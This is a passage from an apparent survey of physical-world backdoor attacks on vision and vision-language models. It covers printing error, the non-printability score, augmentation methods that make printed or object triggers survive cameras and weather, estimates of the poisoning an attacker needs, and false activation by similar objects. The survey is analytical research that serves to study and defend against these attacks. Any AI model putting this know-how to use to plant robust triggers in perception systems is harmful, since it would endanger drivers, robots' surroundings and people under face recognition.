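They attribute the difference to the ultraviolet beam spreading out in bright surroundings until too little reaches the mark, but a beam spreads just as much at night. Contrast is a simpler explanation, because by day the sign also reflects sunlight, which can swamp a faint glow just as glare swamps black ink. The result does not extend to printed stickers, which need ambient light to be visible, whereas a fluorescent trigger works best in the dark.

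### What a printer changes

An ordinary image file can specify about 16.7 million colours, many of which a given printer cannot make. The range of colours a printer can make, called its gamut, depends on the inks and the paper. The printer replaces a colour outside its gamut with one inside it, often a duller one. Colours inside the gamut can also come out wrong if the printer's settings do not suit the paper.

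Paper affects contrast as well as colour. Dry Creek Photo, a printer-profiling service, explains that matte paper scatters some light back to the viewer at every angle, so its darkest black is lighter than that of glossy paper. If black ink reflected 1% as much light as white paper on a glossy print and 4% as much on a matte one, its pixel values would be about 25 and 56 out of 255. However, matte paper reduces glare from a lamp because it spreads out the reflection.

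Printer resolution probably matters less than either. The 6 cm sticker from the earlier examples was 35 pixels wide in a photograph taken from 5 m, so each pixel covered about 1.7 mm of it. A printer that places 300 dots per inch fits about 20 dots into that width. The camera averages those dots, so slightly jagged edges disappear. Jagged edges could matter in a close-up or for a very small trigger.

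Lighting and the camera then change the printed colour again. If $d$ is the colour in the file, $m$ the printer's conversion and $c$ the effect of light and camera, the model receives $c(m(d))$. The two errors can add up or partly cancel. For example, bluish light can partly offset a print that is slightly too yellow. A good match between file and print under one lamp therefore does not guarantee a good match in the photograph.

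### The non-printability score

Research on adversarial examples has a measure for part of this problem, the non-printability score. Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026), in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, credit it to Sharif and colleagues, who fooled face recognisers with printed eyeglass frames in 2016. For a pixel colour $\hat p$ and a set $P$ of printable colours, the original score is

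$$\text{NPS}(\hat p) = \prod_{p \in P} |\hat p - p|,$$

summed over all pixels in the pattern. It is zero when a pixel exactly matches a printable colour. Designers add the score to the quantity they minimise, which steers a pattern towards colours that a printer can make.

The product is hard to interpret as a distance. If colour values run from 0 to 1 and $P$ contains 30 colours, all 0.5 away from the pixel, the score is $0.5^{30}$, or about one billionth, although no printable colour is close. *Fooling automated surveillance cameras* (2019) uses the distance to the nearest printable colour instead:

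$$L_{\text{nps}} = \sum_{\hat p} \min_{p \in P} |\hat p - p|$$

In the same example, this version gives 0.5.

Both scores depend on how well $P$ represents the printer. The 2016 team measured its printer by printing a palette, photographing it and reducing the resulting colours to a set of 30, although Shrestha and colleagues describe the original score as relying on a fixed reference palette. The 2016 team also found that printing and scanning a pattern changed its pixels by 22.9 on average, apparently on the 0–255 scale. The standard deviation was 38.22, so some pixels must have changed far more than the average.

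A low score means that a printer can come close to the colours in the file, but it does not measure how a model will respond to them. Shrestha and colleagues tested how printable colours affect patches designed to stop models from recognising vehicles in aerial pictures. They printed and scanned a chart of 216 colours, then compared patches restricted to the measured colours with patches that used an evenly spaced digital palette. In simulation, the printable colours strengthened the attack against three of six conventional segmentation models, which assign a class to every pixel, but weakened it against a segmentation model that takes text prompts and against two of four object detectors.

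The test with real printed decals detected no effect on the models. It put an upper limit of 13.3% on the success rate, which does not rule out the 12.1% measured in simulation, so the test cannot show whether printing and photography weakened the patches.

*Robustness Analysis against Adversarial Patch Attacks in Fully Unmanned Stores* (2025) states that a digital patch works physically only if the printer reproduces all its colours precisely and the camera identifies them correctly. *Brightness-Restricted Adversarial Attack Patch* (2023) suggests that some patches can tolerate considerable colour error. It simulates printing by randomly changing each colour value by up to a set percentage. The table gives the attack success rate for patches with different brightness limits, where a limit of 1 means no restriction.

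| Colour error | Brightness limit 1 | Brightness limit 0.35 | Brightness limit 0.24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.4% | 89.5% | 74.2% |
| Up to 10% | 87.6% | 84.2% | 68.6% |
| Up to 15% | 85.9% | 77.6% | 43.2% |
| Up to 20% | 83.3% | 67.2% | 27.3% |

At the 20% setting, the dimmest patch lost nearly two thirds of its success, while the unrestricted one lost less than a tenth. The colours in a dim pattern differ less from each other, so errors may affect it more. But random noise is a poor model of printing errors, because a printer tends to shift a given colour in the same direction everywhere. Random errors average out when a camera views the patch from far away, but a consistent shift remains.

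These results concern adversarial patches, not backdoors. A backdoor attacker can choose the trigger before training and so avoid unprintable colours. The amount of error the model tolerates then depends on what it learned from the poisoned images, which the non-printability score does not measure.

### Printed stickers in BadCLIP++

*BadCLIP++* contains one of the broadest tests of printed backdoor triggers. Liang and colleagues designed a black-and-white pattern resembling a QR code and trained CLIP to associate it with bananas. They stamped the pattern, 16 pixels wide, at random positions in the poisoned images. They then tested printed stickers of this pattern, a plain patch and the triggers of several other attacks. The low rate reported earlier for a photographed plain patch comes from this test.

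The photographs included changes in distance, viewing angle and lighting, partial occlusion, and rotated and slightly bent stickers. The printing errors came from using ordinary printers and were not a deliberate test condition. The researchers used the digitally trained models without further adjustment.

| Attack | ASR, stamped trigger | ASR, printed and photographed trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Patch in the style of Gu and colleagues | 97.00% | 17.86% |
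| TrojVQA | 98.25% | 16.00% |
| BadEncoder | 88.97% | 0.00% |
| BadCLIP | 98.81% | 0.00% |
| BadCLIP++ | 99.99% | 65.03% |

The table omits a sixth attack, VLTrojan, because it had hardly worked even with a stamped trigger.

The overall rates are evidence that the new backdoor survived printing and photography better than the others. The size of the advantage is uncertain because the paper does not appear to give the number of photographs. The margin of error for a rate of 65% would be about 9 percentage points either way with 100 independent photographs, and about 3 with 1,000. Repeated photographs of the same sticker are not independent, so the true uncertainty would be larger.

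Liang and colleagues report no separate success rates for light, rotation, occlusion or printing error. They only show example photographs and describe which attacks worked under which conditions. Some of these descriptions are hard to reconcile with the numbers. They write that BadCLIP could activate the model from some viewpoints, but its measured ASR was 0.00%. They also describe the new trigger as stable under rotation, occlusion and printing errors, but their limitations section says that it remains sensitive to angle, illumination and partial occlusion. Its overall failure rate of about 35% fits the limitations section better.

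The comparison also does not show why the new trigger did better. A black-and-white pattern is easy to print with little colour error, but the attacks also differed in other ways. For example, BadCLIP's poisoned images always had the trigger in the centre, so its failure may have more to do with the sticker's position than with printing or light.

### Printing error on its own

No published backdoor study appears to have measured printing error alone. Such a test would need to vary the print quality while keeping the light, camera and position constant. Pasquini and Böhme made the closest comparison, between a printed trigger and a matching stamped copy, but the printed trigger had also passed through a webcam, so their test measured the combined effect of printer, light and camera.

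Two recent studies address a different question, whether the choice of trigger colour affects the attack. *Color Matters* (2026) studies backdoors that make a model confuse black and blond hair, with a mask or sunglasses as the trigger. When the target class was blond hair, changing the mask from black to white raised the ASR from 84.70% to 91.70%. When the target was black hair, the ASR was 99.90% with the black mask and 91.30% with the white one. A colour that resembled the target class seemed to help. Dunnett and colleagues, by contrast, found that green, red, yellow and multi-coloured squares worked about as well as their usual blue square in object detectors.

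Both studies concern the colour an attacker chooses for the trigger, not how accurately that colour prints. A backdoor might work equally well with a blue or a red trigger but fail if the blue one prints as purple.

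## Training on simulated physical changes

Many of the failures at long range, at wide angles and in unusual light probably occur because the poisoned images showed the trigger in too few forms. The usual remedy is physical-transformation augmentation, which randomly scales, rotates, tilts, relights or degrades the poisoned images during training so that the model also learns to respond to imperfect views of the trigger. In some tests with a real camera, this raised the attack success rate (ASR) from near zero to about 80%. But few studies identify which changes helped, and most of the methods require the attacker to run the training.

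### Averaging over imagined photographs

The idea comes from work on adversarial examples. Someone who prints a pattern to fool an untampered model cannot know exactly how a camera will see it. In 2018 Athalye and colleagues proposed optimising the pattern's average effect over many simulated views, a method they called expectation over transformation. If $\delta$ is the pattern and $T$ is a random change drawn from a chosen distribution $\mathcal{T}$, the aim is

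$$\max_{\delta}\; \mathbb{E}_{T\sim\mathcal{T}}\big[\log p_\theta\big(y_t \mid T(x\oplus\delta)\big)\big],$$

where $p_\theta$ is the probability that the model assigns to the attacker's label. The weights $\theta$ stay fixed and only the pattern changes.

Programs estimate this average from random samples. *The Outline of Deception* (2025), which designs adversarial patches for traffic signs, draws four random changes at a time and averages the resulting adjustments. Each draw combines a rotation of up to 15° either way, scaling by 0.9 to 1.1, and small changes in brightness and contrast. More draws would make the patch more robust but require proportionally more computation.

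A backdoor attacker can apply the same idea to the weights instead. The trigger stays fixed, and the training loss averages over changes to each poisoned image:

$$\min_\theta \; \sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(f_\theta(x_i),\, y_i\big) \;+\; \sum_{j=1}^{m} \mathbb{E}_{T\sim\mathcal{T}}\Big[\ell\big(f_\theta(T(x'_j)),\, y_t\big)\Big]$$

Li and colleagues write the objective in much this way and estimate it by applying one random change to each poisoned image every time training uses it. One change at a time is enough because training goes through the same images many times. In *DETOUR*, training with randomly varied triggers took less than 1% longer than clean training over 50 passes through the data.

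An attacker can also optimise the trigger and the weights in turn. *Once Poisoned, Arbitrarily Controlled* (2026) studies backdoors in models that take both pictures and text. Its visible triggers survived the ShrinkPad defence, which shrinks a picture and pads its borders, but its nearly invisible ones did not. The researchers therefore used expectation over transformation to design a more robust faint trigger, which changes no pixel by more than 16 on the 0–255 scale.

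### Five transformations for a face recogniser

*Robust Backdoor Attacks against Deep Neural Networks in Real Physical World* (Xue, He and colleagues, 2021) reports the best-known test of augmentation with real triggers. Its method, PTB (physical transformations for backdoors), changes the poisoned photographs in five ways.

| Transformation | What it imitates | Published range |
|---|---|---|
| Distance | A face nearer to the camera or farther away | Scaling by 0.8 to 1.2 |
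| Angle | A camera to one side, above or below | 0° to 90°, horizontally and vertically |
| Rotation | A head leaning sideways | None given |
| Brightness | Different lighting | None given |
| Gaussian noise | Errors from capture and processing | None given |

Each time training uses a poisoned photograph, PTB has a 50% chance of leaving it unchanged, which keeps the ordinary view of the trigger in the training data.

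Xue and colleagues retrained the last three layers of VGGFace, a 16-layer face recogniser, to identify 100 people. They added 50 poisoned photographs to a training set of 10,000 images, a poisoning rate of about 0.5%, far below the 25% to 30% that Wenger and colleagues used. The triggers in both training and testing were real objects photographed on real faces.

They tested each backdoor in a "simple" scene, with no difficult physical conditions, and in a "complex" scene, with a variety of them. Each setting had 20 photographs. The table gives the average ASR over five models with different target people, with the range from worst model to best in brackets.

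| Trigger | Simple, without PTB | Simple, with PTB | Complex, without PTB | Complex, with PTB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black 6 cm square on the forehead | 91% | 99% | 5% (0–25%) | 78% (65–90%) |
| Black triangle | 96% | 97% | 11% (0–35%) | 82% (60–95%) |
| Black-framed glasses | 96% | 100% | 9% (0–20%) | 79% (70–90%) |
| Black 6 cm square on the chin | 87% | 97% | 10% (0–30%) | 75% (65–85%) |

The improvement in the complex scene is too consistent to come from just one trigger or one target. The worst model with PTB (60%) did better than the best model without it (35%). The simple scene left little room for improvement.

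In a further test with one target person, Xue and colleagues used between 5 and 100 poisoned photographs. With 50 photographs, the ASR in the complex scene was 90% when they used PTB and 15% when they did not. Using more than 50 did not make up for failing to vary the photographs with PTB.

The reason PTB worked is much less clear. Xue and colleagues do not break down the complex-scene results by distance, angle or light, and they never test one transformation alone, so all of the gain might come from one or two of the five. Other work suggests that such changes can differ greatly in importance. *Backdoor Attacks on Prompt-Driven Video Segmentation Foundation Models* (2025) applies simulated changes one at a time to a patch trigger, in models that outline an object after the user marks it. When the user marked the object with a point, the ASR was 91.8% with the original trigger and stayed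 between 91.6% and 92.0% after changes of brightness and colour, so an attacker facing that model would gain almost nothing from brightness augmentation. The ASR fell to 76.4% with a half-size trigger, 73.8% with local motion blur and 68.1% with three quarters of the trigger covered.

PTB's transformations also only roughly imitate physical changes. Tilting a photograph in software treats the face as flat, so it never shows the side of the nose or the curve of a sticker around the forehead. At 90°, a flat picture has no width. If the program draws angles evenly, a sixth of its tilts in each direction exceed 75° and shrink the picture to about a quarter of its width or less. Those images keep the target label even though little of the trigger remains.

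Because PTB transforms only the poisoned photographs, a strongly squeezed or noisy face in training is nearly always labeled with the target's name. The model could learn to give that name to distorted faces in general. The simple-scene results show that the trigger works without distortion, but part of the 78% in the complex scene could come from the conditions rather than the trigger. Photographs taken in the same conditions without the trigger would show whether it does, but Xue and colleagues report none.

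### Random flips and shrinking

Li and colleagues showed that mirroring or shrinking an image could disable a backdoor. To strengthen their attacks, they randomly mirrored each poisoned image during training, then shrank it by up to four pixels and padded it back to 32 pixels.

After this training, the solid patch had an ASR of 100% on both networks, whether or not the defender flipped or shrank the test pictures. The blended patch stayed at 98.7% or higher. The same defences had reduced the ASR of most ordinary backdoors to below 5%. But the defender used the same changes that the attacker had trained on, with the same limit of four pixels. The test shows that a network can learn a moving trigger from enough examples, but not how well the backdoor works under other changes.

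Training on simulated physical changes raised the symmetric trigger's ASR on VGG-19 from 67.1% to 97.2% after a two-pixel shrink, but lowered it from 95.6% to 86.0% on unchanged pictures. Li and colleagues point out that this attack poisoned fewer images, which makes a randomly changing trigger harder to learn. The backdoor may have worked better on shrunken pictures than on unchanged ones because it was trained mostly on shrunken copies. It may also have partly learned to respond to the black borders, since the attack shrank only poisoned images. Ordinary random cropping often adds black borders to clean images too, which would weaken that cue.

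Li and colleagues then printed some of the attacked pictures and photographed them from near and far. The strengthened backdoor produced the target class for every picture they show, and the ordinary one failed, but they give no success rates. The trigger and its background were also on a single flat print, which is an easier case than a sticker on a solid object. A distant photograph may also include a margin around the print, so this test cannot rule out the border explanation.

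### Training on the hardest changes

Qian and colleagues argue that the space of physical changes is too large to sample well. Their malicious adversarial training instead looks for changes that the backdoor handles badly. It alternates between two steps, which in simplified form are

$$\Delta^* = \arg\max_{\Delta}\big[L_v(\Delta) - L_y(\Delta)\big], \qquad \min_\theta\; L_B\big(f_\theta(x'+\Delta^*),\, \hat y\big).$$

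The first step computes a disturbance $\Delta$ of the trigger's pixels. The term $L_v$ is large when the disturbance changes the features inside the detector, and $L_y$ is small when the detector reports the person correctly. The resulting disturbance tends to stop the backdoor from working. The second step adjusts the detector's weights so that it gives the attacker's answer $\hat y$ despite the disturbance, which here means missing the person.

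The table shows the effect on stamped triggers. Both detectors had learned the variable-size trigger, so the difference should come from the adversarial training.

| Change to the test picture | ASR before adversarial training | ASR after adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise, variance 0.3 | 58.70% | 82.14% |
| Random noise, variance 0.4 | 48.07% | 66.75% |
| Motion blur, setting 20 | 76.28% | 81.46% |
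| Motion blur, setting 75 | 10.38% | 15.37% |
| Colour saturation × 0.2 | 25.37% | 45.08% |
| Colour saturation × 0.8 | 55.41% | 67.81% |
| Colour saturation × 1.2 | 15.98% | 37.95% |

Training on noisy images helped most against noise, recovering almost all of the loss at a noise variance of 0.3. It did little against the strongest blur, which removes the trigger's detail.

The saturation test, which is meant to represent lighting, changes only how vivid colours are, whereas real light also changes brightness and casts shadows. The setting of 1.2 must also be harsher than it sounds, because a detector with no backdoor did much worse on it too. Qian and colleagues changed the strength of the light source itself in their rendered virtual world. Their full method hid the person in 87.50% of cases under the weakest light, 95.83% under medium light and 58.33% under the strongest, compared with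 4.16%, 79.16% and 8.33% for the baseline backdoor. As in their distance test, part of this advantage may come from the variable-size trigger.

Qian and colleagues also trained detectors with one kind of augmentation at a time, which Xue and colleagues had not done.

| Training of the detector | ASR |
|---|---|
| Earlier backdoor without augmentation | 20.35% |
| Distance changes only | 21.38% |
| Rotation only | 23.99% |
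| Brightness only | 18.14% |
| Gaussian noise only | 17.29% |
| Trigger scaled to each person | 85.86% |

None of the single augmentations made much difference. Qian and colleagues conclude that one transformation covers too few of the possible changes. That may be right, but they did not test it by training a detector on all four together. The result for distance is especially puzzling, because that detector was also trained on triggers of different sizes. They give no range for the scaling, so the sizes may not have matched those in the test. Choosing the right changes seems to have mattered more here than just adding some.

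### Varying the object as well as the picture

Transforming a flat picture of a solid object cannot show a new side of it. In *Detector Collapse*, Zhang and colleagues used an image-generating model to add basketballs to the training pictures. The model fitted a reference basketball to each scene, so the balls varied in appearance and the researchers did not have to photograph one in many places.

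In the camera tests, the real basketball with varied training beat the flat picture with fixed training by an average of 28 percentage points across the five angles and 37 across the five distances. Because both the object and the training differed, measuring how much of the gain came from the varied training would have required a third test, with the real ball in front of the detector trained on the flat picture.

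*DETOUR* varies the view, size and position of the mug it pastes into training images. According to the published algorithm, the program draws a new size and position for every poisoned image but only one view of the mug for each pass through the data. Training the detector took 20 passes, so it would have included at most 20 views.

The researchers then pasted a 50-pixel mug at positions across the whole test image, with a randomly chosen view at each position. The ASR averaged 91.35% over positions and six attack goals, compared with 20.54% for a backdoor in the style of Gu and colleagues. With a 70-pixel trigger, the averages were 87.35% and 19.41%.

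These results required poisoning a large share of the training images: 30% for goals that change labels and 70% for goals that make objects disappear. For most goals, the detector still performed almost normally on clean images. The exception was the backdoor that makes the detector report nonexistent objects with arbitrary labels. With that backdoor, the detector's mean average precision, a standard detection score, was 64.44%, compared with 72.24% for a clean detector.

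Every success rate reported in *DETOUR* comes from pasted views, not from a camera test, although the paper describes the backdoor as reliable under different viewing angles and distances. The test views also appear to come from the same set as the training views. The experiments are good evidence that the detector learned many positions and at least two sizes, but much weaker evidence that the backdoor would work at an angle the researchers had not photographed, or with a real mug in front of a camera. The researchers also do not remove the varied views or the varied sizes in turn to measure what each contributes.

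### Mud as a trigger for lane detection

*Towards Robust Physical-world Backdoor Attacks on Lane Detection* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) presents BadLANE, an attack on software that finds lane markings for a car. BadLANE varies the trigger itself, not just the views of it, and the trigger has no fixed shape. Each poisoned image contains 900 brown pixels scattered within a randomly placed 100×100-pixel square to imitate mud on the road or the lens. The model learns to respond to enough brown pixels, so a change of viewing angle matters less.

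The second part of the method deals with sunlight, shadow, rain and snow. A generator learns to produce triggers that affect a lane detector's internal features in a similar way to mud in those conditions. The researchers call this meta-learning because the generator trains on many small tasks, each pairing a road image with mud in one condition. Most of the poisoned images contain generated triggers, and a smaller number contain brown pixels with simulated weather.

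Zhang, Liu and colleagues removed the two parts in turn. The table gives average ASRs over changes in the trigger's position, shape, viewpoint and size ("view"), and over the four environmental conditions ("weather"). The version with neither part used a fixed brown square.

| Lane detector | Full method, view / weather | Without meta-learning, view / weather | Fixed brown square, view / weather |
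|---|---|---|---|
| LaneATT | 92.54% / 93.07% | 92.31% / 83.12% | 71.25% / 79.33% |
| UFLD v2 | 89.84% / 94.01% | 91.39% / 84.95% | 72.02% / 69.84% |
| PolyLaneNet | 81.17% / 86.07% | 84.31% / 75.58% | 70.87% / 70.47% |
| RESA | 94.39% / 96.11% | 94.11% / 90.66% | 73.63% / 80.99% |

The shapeless trigger accounts for the gain of 13 to 21 percentage points under changes of view. Meta-learning adds 5 to 10 points under changes of weather but has almost no effect under changes of view, where it slightly lowers the rate on two detectors. These results separate the effects of the two components more clearly than PTB does. However, the paper does not make clear whether the version without meta-learning was still trained on any images with simulated weather. If it was not, plain weather augmentation might have produced much of the gain attributed to meta-learning.

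The percentages also mean something different from those for face recognition. The attacker wanted every lane to appear 60 pixels to one side, and the ASR is the share of lane points that the detector places within 20 pixels of the attacker's positions. On PolyLaneNet, a fixed white patch scored between 52.60% and 52.91% in every condition, including the unchanged one. That backdoor evidently failed, so a detector that ignores the trigger may score about 53%. If so, the 71.25% for the fixed square on LaneATT is less than halfway from no effect to full success.

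The physical test used a small robot car on an indoor model road. For each setting, the researchers ran the car 20 times and counted the attack as successful if the car left its lane.

| Setting | Clean road and lens | Mud sticker on the road | Dirt on the lens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level camera, about 100 lux | 5% | 95% | 85% |
| Camera tilted down by 30°, about 100 lux | 5% | 90% | 85% |
| Level camera, about 1,000 lux | 10% | 90% | 75% |

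Unlike most tests of physical backdoors, this one includes runs without a trigger, which show that the mud caused most of the failures. The conditions were fairly gentle, however. The stickers were A4-sized and placed on a model road, and direct sunlight can be a hundred times brighter than 1,000 lux. Zhang, Liu and colleagues also did not drive the car with a clean detector or with a fixed-trigger backdoor. The runs therefore show that their backdoor works on the robot, but not how much of its success comes from the shapeless trigger or the meta-learning. Using a trigger as common as mud makes false activation more likely.

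### Augmentation on a real robot

Huang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *When Backdoors Meet Partial Observability*, tested similar augmentation on a task other than recognition or detection. Their target is a wheeled robot that learned in a simulator to reach a goal without hitting obstacles. It steers with a camera and a laser range sensor. The trigger is a printed patch on the floor, which makes the robot turn, stop or drive straight ahead when the attacker wants.

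An image-generating model produces a variety of patches for training. These are then scaled, tilted, rotated, partly covered, and changed in brightness, contrast and colour. The attack success rate on the real robot was 83.5%.

Augmentation was not enough by itself. Huang and colleagues gave three earlier attacks the same augmentation, and they reached 34.5%, 57.0% and 21.3%. The researchers attribute the difference to their varied patches. They argue that the laser readings differ on every run and the attacker cannot control them, so a backdoor trained on a single pattern learns that pattern only in combination with certain readings. The attacks also differ in other ways, including which moments of the training they poison, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the patches. Nor does it show how much the augmentation contributed, because all four attacks used it.

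### Who could use these methods

An attacker who runs the training can transform a poisoned image differently each time it is used. An attacker who can only add images to someone else's dataset must choose every variation in advance. The studies differ in which attacker they assume.

| Method | What the attacker needs | Test with a camera |
|---|---|---|
| PTB (Xue and colleagues) | Control of training, to change poisoned images at every step | Faces with real triggers |
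| Random flip and shrink (Li and colleagues) | Control of training, for the same reason | A few printed pictures, no rates |
| Malicious adversarial training (Qian and colleagues) | Control of training, to compute disturbances from the current weights | Videos of a printed T-shirt |
| *Detector Collapse* (Zhang and colleagues) | Control of training, including the loss | Printed patterns and a real ball |
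| *DETOUR* | Control of the model and its training | None |
| BadLANE (Zhang, Liu and colleagues) | The dataset, and a clean model of the same type | Robot car |
| Varied floor patches (Huang and colleagues) | Access to the training process | Robot |

Two of the papers describe a weaker attacker than their methods need. Xue and colleagues present PTB as data poisoning, but the attacker transforms the photographs "at each iteration of the model training". Huang and colleagues state that their attacker can alter only a small share of the training data. But their method poisons the moments that matter most to the robot's learning, which it identifies from values the training program computes as it runs.

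The methods are still realistic, because many organisations outsource training or download finished models. However, a success rate from PTB should not be used to judge the risk from a few bad images in a public dataset.

A data poisoner who can supply only fixed files would need many more images to match the variety PTB creates during training. PTB uses 50 photographs 30 times each and transforms about half of these 1,500 appearances, each in its own way. Supplying the same 750 variations along with the 50 originals would take roughly 800 poisoned images. In a set with 10,000 clean images, that is a poisoning rate of about 7%, which the owner would notice much more easily than 0.5%. Fewer variations might do nearly as well, but Xue and colleagues did not test a fixed set.

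Some of the other methods are better suited to fixed files. Qian and colleagues could have prepared their variable-size triggers in advance, and those triggers alone accounted for most of the success in their stamped tests. The generated basketballs could also have been prepared in advance, though the special loss in *Detector Collapse* could not. Ma and colleagues needed only about 500 varied photographs of a real shirt, and *CIS-BA* relabelled ordinary photographs. Both achieved high success rates on video, so not every trigger needs fresh changes at every training step.

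The owner of the training program usually also applies augmentation to make the model more accurate. Random crops, flips and colour changes would then give a data poisoner more variations of the trigger without extra work. They could also weaken the backdoor by cropping the trigger out or making it too faint to learn. Because they change clean images in the same way, distortion would no longer be a clue to the target class, and the model would have to rely on the trigger itself. The relative strength of these effects presumably depends on the trigger's size and position. None of these experiments varies the owner's augmentation while keeping the poisoned images the same.

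### Conditions outside the simulated range

The training loss covers only the physical changes that the attacker chose to simulate. Under other changes, whether the trigger works depends on how well the model generalises.

In the first case, the trigger is still clear in the picture but appears in a form the model never learned. PTB scales the trigger by 0.8 to 1.2, which corresponds to moving a camera from 1 m away to between about 0.83 m and 1.25 m. A face recogniser's cropping step removes most of that size difference, but pictures taken at long range still lose detail, and PTB does not simulate this because it includes no blur. Changing the brightness of a whole photograph also does not simulate glare or a shadow across half the trigger. The backdoor may still work in such conditions, since features learned from some changes can carry over to others, but the training loss does not ensure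 this. Simulating a wider range of changes could help.

The second kind of failure occurs when the trigger is too small, too blurred or out of sight, so the picture no longer contains its information. More augmentation cannot restore that information and can even do harm, because the model still has to produce the target class for images in which it cannot find the trigger, and the easiest way to do that is to favour the target class in general. *DETOUR* gives this explanation for the biased detectors that resulted from very faint superimposed triggers. It also limited how small the mug could become in training.

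An attacker therefore has to choose a range that is wide enough for the intended place but not so wide that the trigger disappears, which is hard without knowing the camera and the scene. *Towards Stealthy and Effective Backdoor Attacks on Lane Detection* (2025) shows that a large gap can remain between results in simulation and on real photographs. The researchers photographed two types of traffic cone on four closed roads, by day and by night, and tested a model that had not been retrained on such photographs. The ASR over 100 images was 57%, lower than in simulation. When they added artificial rain, blur or occlusion to the same photographs, the ASR fell to 45%, 48% and 49% respectively. The researchers call these further drops slight, and the drops are smaller than many of the losses from single changes in other studies, but the backdoor had already failed in 43 of the 100 photographs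 before these effects were added.

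## Accidental activation by similar objects

Physical-transformation augmentation is meant to make a backdoor respond to more versions of its trigger. But a reliable backdoor must also stay inactive when the trigger is absent, and a model that responds to a tilted, dim or half-hidden bandana may also respond to a scarf. Few studies of physical triggers have measured how often this happens.

### What the attack success rate leaves out

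The false activation rate is the share of images with a similar object, but not the trigger, that activate the backdoor. If $s$ is an object from a set $S$ of similar objects, and $c$ is again the effect of the capture chain, then

$$\text{FAR}_S = \Pr_{x,\; s \sim S,\; c \sim C}\big[f_\theta(c(x \oplus s)) = y_t\big].$$

The attack success rate (ASR) is measured only on images that contain the trigger, so a model that has learned one particular bandana and a model that has learned "cloth on the head" could both score 100%. Clean accuracy won't show the difference either if nobody in the clean test photographs wears anything similar.

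Even a low false activation rate can matter, because similar objects are usually far more common than the trigger. Suppose one person wearing the trigger and 1,000 people wearing other hats or scarves walk past a camera. If 5% of those other items activate the backdoor, it activates for about 50 people who have nothing to do with the attack.

### Everyday accessories

Wenger and colleagues tested the bandana and sunglasses backdoors on new photographs of people wearing 26 common accessories, including masks, scarves, headbands and jewellery. More than half of the accessories activated the bandana backdoor over 50% of the time, with especially high rates for hats and for headbands of several colours. The accessories activated the sunglasses backdoor about 20% of the time on average. Yet the two backdoors scored almost the same on the usual measurements, with clean accuracy of 100% and attack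 success rates of 98% and 99% on the VGG16 network.

The researchers then tried 15 other pairs of sunglasses, and only one ever activated the sunglasses backdoor. Even if that pair activated it every time, the average activation rate across the 15 pairs would be below 7%, about a third of the average for the 26 accessories. Human judgments of visual similarity are evidently a poor guide to what will activate a backdoor.

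Three of the ten people in the clean training data wore eyeglasses. When Wenger and colleagues trained new models on only the other seven, all 15 pairs of sunglasses activated the backdoor 100% of the time. The average activation rate for the other 26 accessories rose above 50%.

The training loss may explain this. A model that gave the target class to anyone wearing glasses would mislabel the clean photographs of the eyeglass wearers, which would increase the loss. Without those photographs, the training data had no examples that would penalize such a rule. This doesn't fully explain why the original models rejected 14 pairs of sunglasses, because a rule based on dark lenses would also have separated the trigger from ordinary eyeglasses.

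Removing three people also left the models with fewer faces and fewer possible answers. Random guessing among seven people would pick the target only 14% of the time. The smaller number of answers therefore cannot account for a rate of 100%, but it could have contributed to the rise for the other accessories. Removing three people without eyeglasses instead would have shown how much it contributed.

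The experiment suggests that a backdoor's precision depends partly on clean data that the attacker may not control. With the same poisoned photographs, one organisation's face recogniser could respond only to the intended trigger, while another's could also respond to similar objects.

If the target person usually wears eyeglasses, a model can mistake other people in sunglasses for the target even when its training data has not been poisoned. In *Towards Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in the Physical World*, Dao, Le and colleagues (2024) chose a target who wore black eyeglasses in most of the clean photographs, and a second person who wore none. They trained a ResNet50 model without poisoned images, then tested it on 121 photographs of the second person in sunglasses. It identified that person as the target in 26.21% of them. After they added 12 photographs of the target in sunglasses to the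 training data, the rate rose to 75.21%.

A false activation rate is hard to interpret without the corresponding rate for a model that has no backdoor. Some of the 20% average for the sunglasses backdoor could arise because the model ordinarily mixes up people whose faces are partly covered.

### Training on correctly labelled examples

An attacker can imitate the effect of the eyeglass wearers on purpose. Wenger and colleagues photographed their volunteers in five other bandanas, labelled each photograph with the wearer's real name and added the photographs to the training data. The retrained models responded to the 26 accessories much less often, but some false activations remained. The supplement to the conference paper does not give the ASR of the retrained models, so it is unclear whether the extra photographs also weakened the response to the real trigger.

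Dao and colleagues measured false activation for a different kind of attack, meant to work only when one chosen person wears the trigger. Their poisoned images are correctly labelled photographs of the target person with faint computed changes and no visible trigger. For each trigger, they selected three similar objects and photographed people wearing them. They also measured how often the backdoor activated when anyone other than the chosen person wore the real trigger. In a second version of the attack, they added "repel terms" to the optimisation objective to penalise activation by those other people.

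| Trigger | Version | ASR | Similar object on the chosen person | Real trigger on other people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake beard | Original | 98.7% | 50.8% | 12.5% |
| Fake beard | With repel terms | 98.7% | 49.7% | 3.9% |
| Sunglasses | Original | 97.5% | 0.7% | 13.9% |
| Sunglasses | With repel terms | 97.5% | 0.9% | 2.5% |

The fake beard and the sunglasses differ by about one percentage point in attack success rate but by 50 points in false activation. The repel terms, which covered other people but not similar objects, reduced activations by other people and hardly changed the response to similar objects. Dao and colleagues point out that an attacker cannot anticipate every similar object.

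These figures do not show that sunglasses are a more precise trigger than a beard, because the two tests used different pairs of people. Dao and colleagues also call their choice of similar objects entirely subjective, and the objects they compared with sunglasses included headbands, which are not very similar.

### Shirts, mugs and umbrellas

Ma and colleagues tested whether other colours of their bear T-shirt would hide the wearer. Five students wore the shirt in five colours and took turns wearing the blue one, which was the trigger. In the example frames, the detector missed only the student in blue. Its training images included correctly labelled people in the black and yellow shirts, but not in the red and grey ones. This suggests that training on a few correctly labelled colours can keep a model from treating other colours as the trigger. Ma and colleagues don't report a false activation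 rate or a test with a different logo on a blue shirt.

*FlipVLA* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a backdoor that makes a simulated robot fail its task when a red mug is in view. The researchers installed it by changing the stored weights of the robot's model instead of poisoning its training data, and they designed it to ignore other objects. The robot never completed its task with an unrotated red mug in the scene, but it succeeded 92% to 99% of the time with green, blue, yellow or cyan mugs at various rotations.

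Orange mugs reduced success to between 65% and 83%, 13 to 31 percentage points lower than with a green mug at the same rotation. Purple mugs also reduced success at most rotations. False activation therefore seems to increase gradually as an object's colour approaches the trigger's. Warm light in a real room could make an orange mug look redder, but the colour test did not vary the light.

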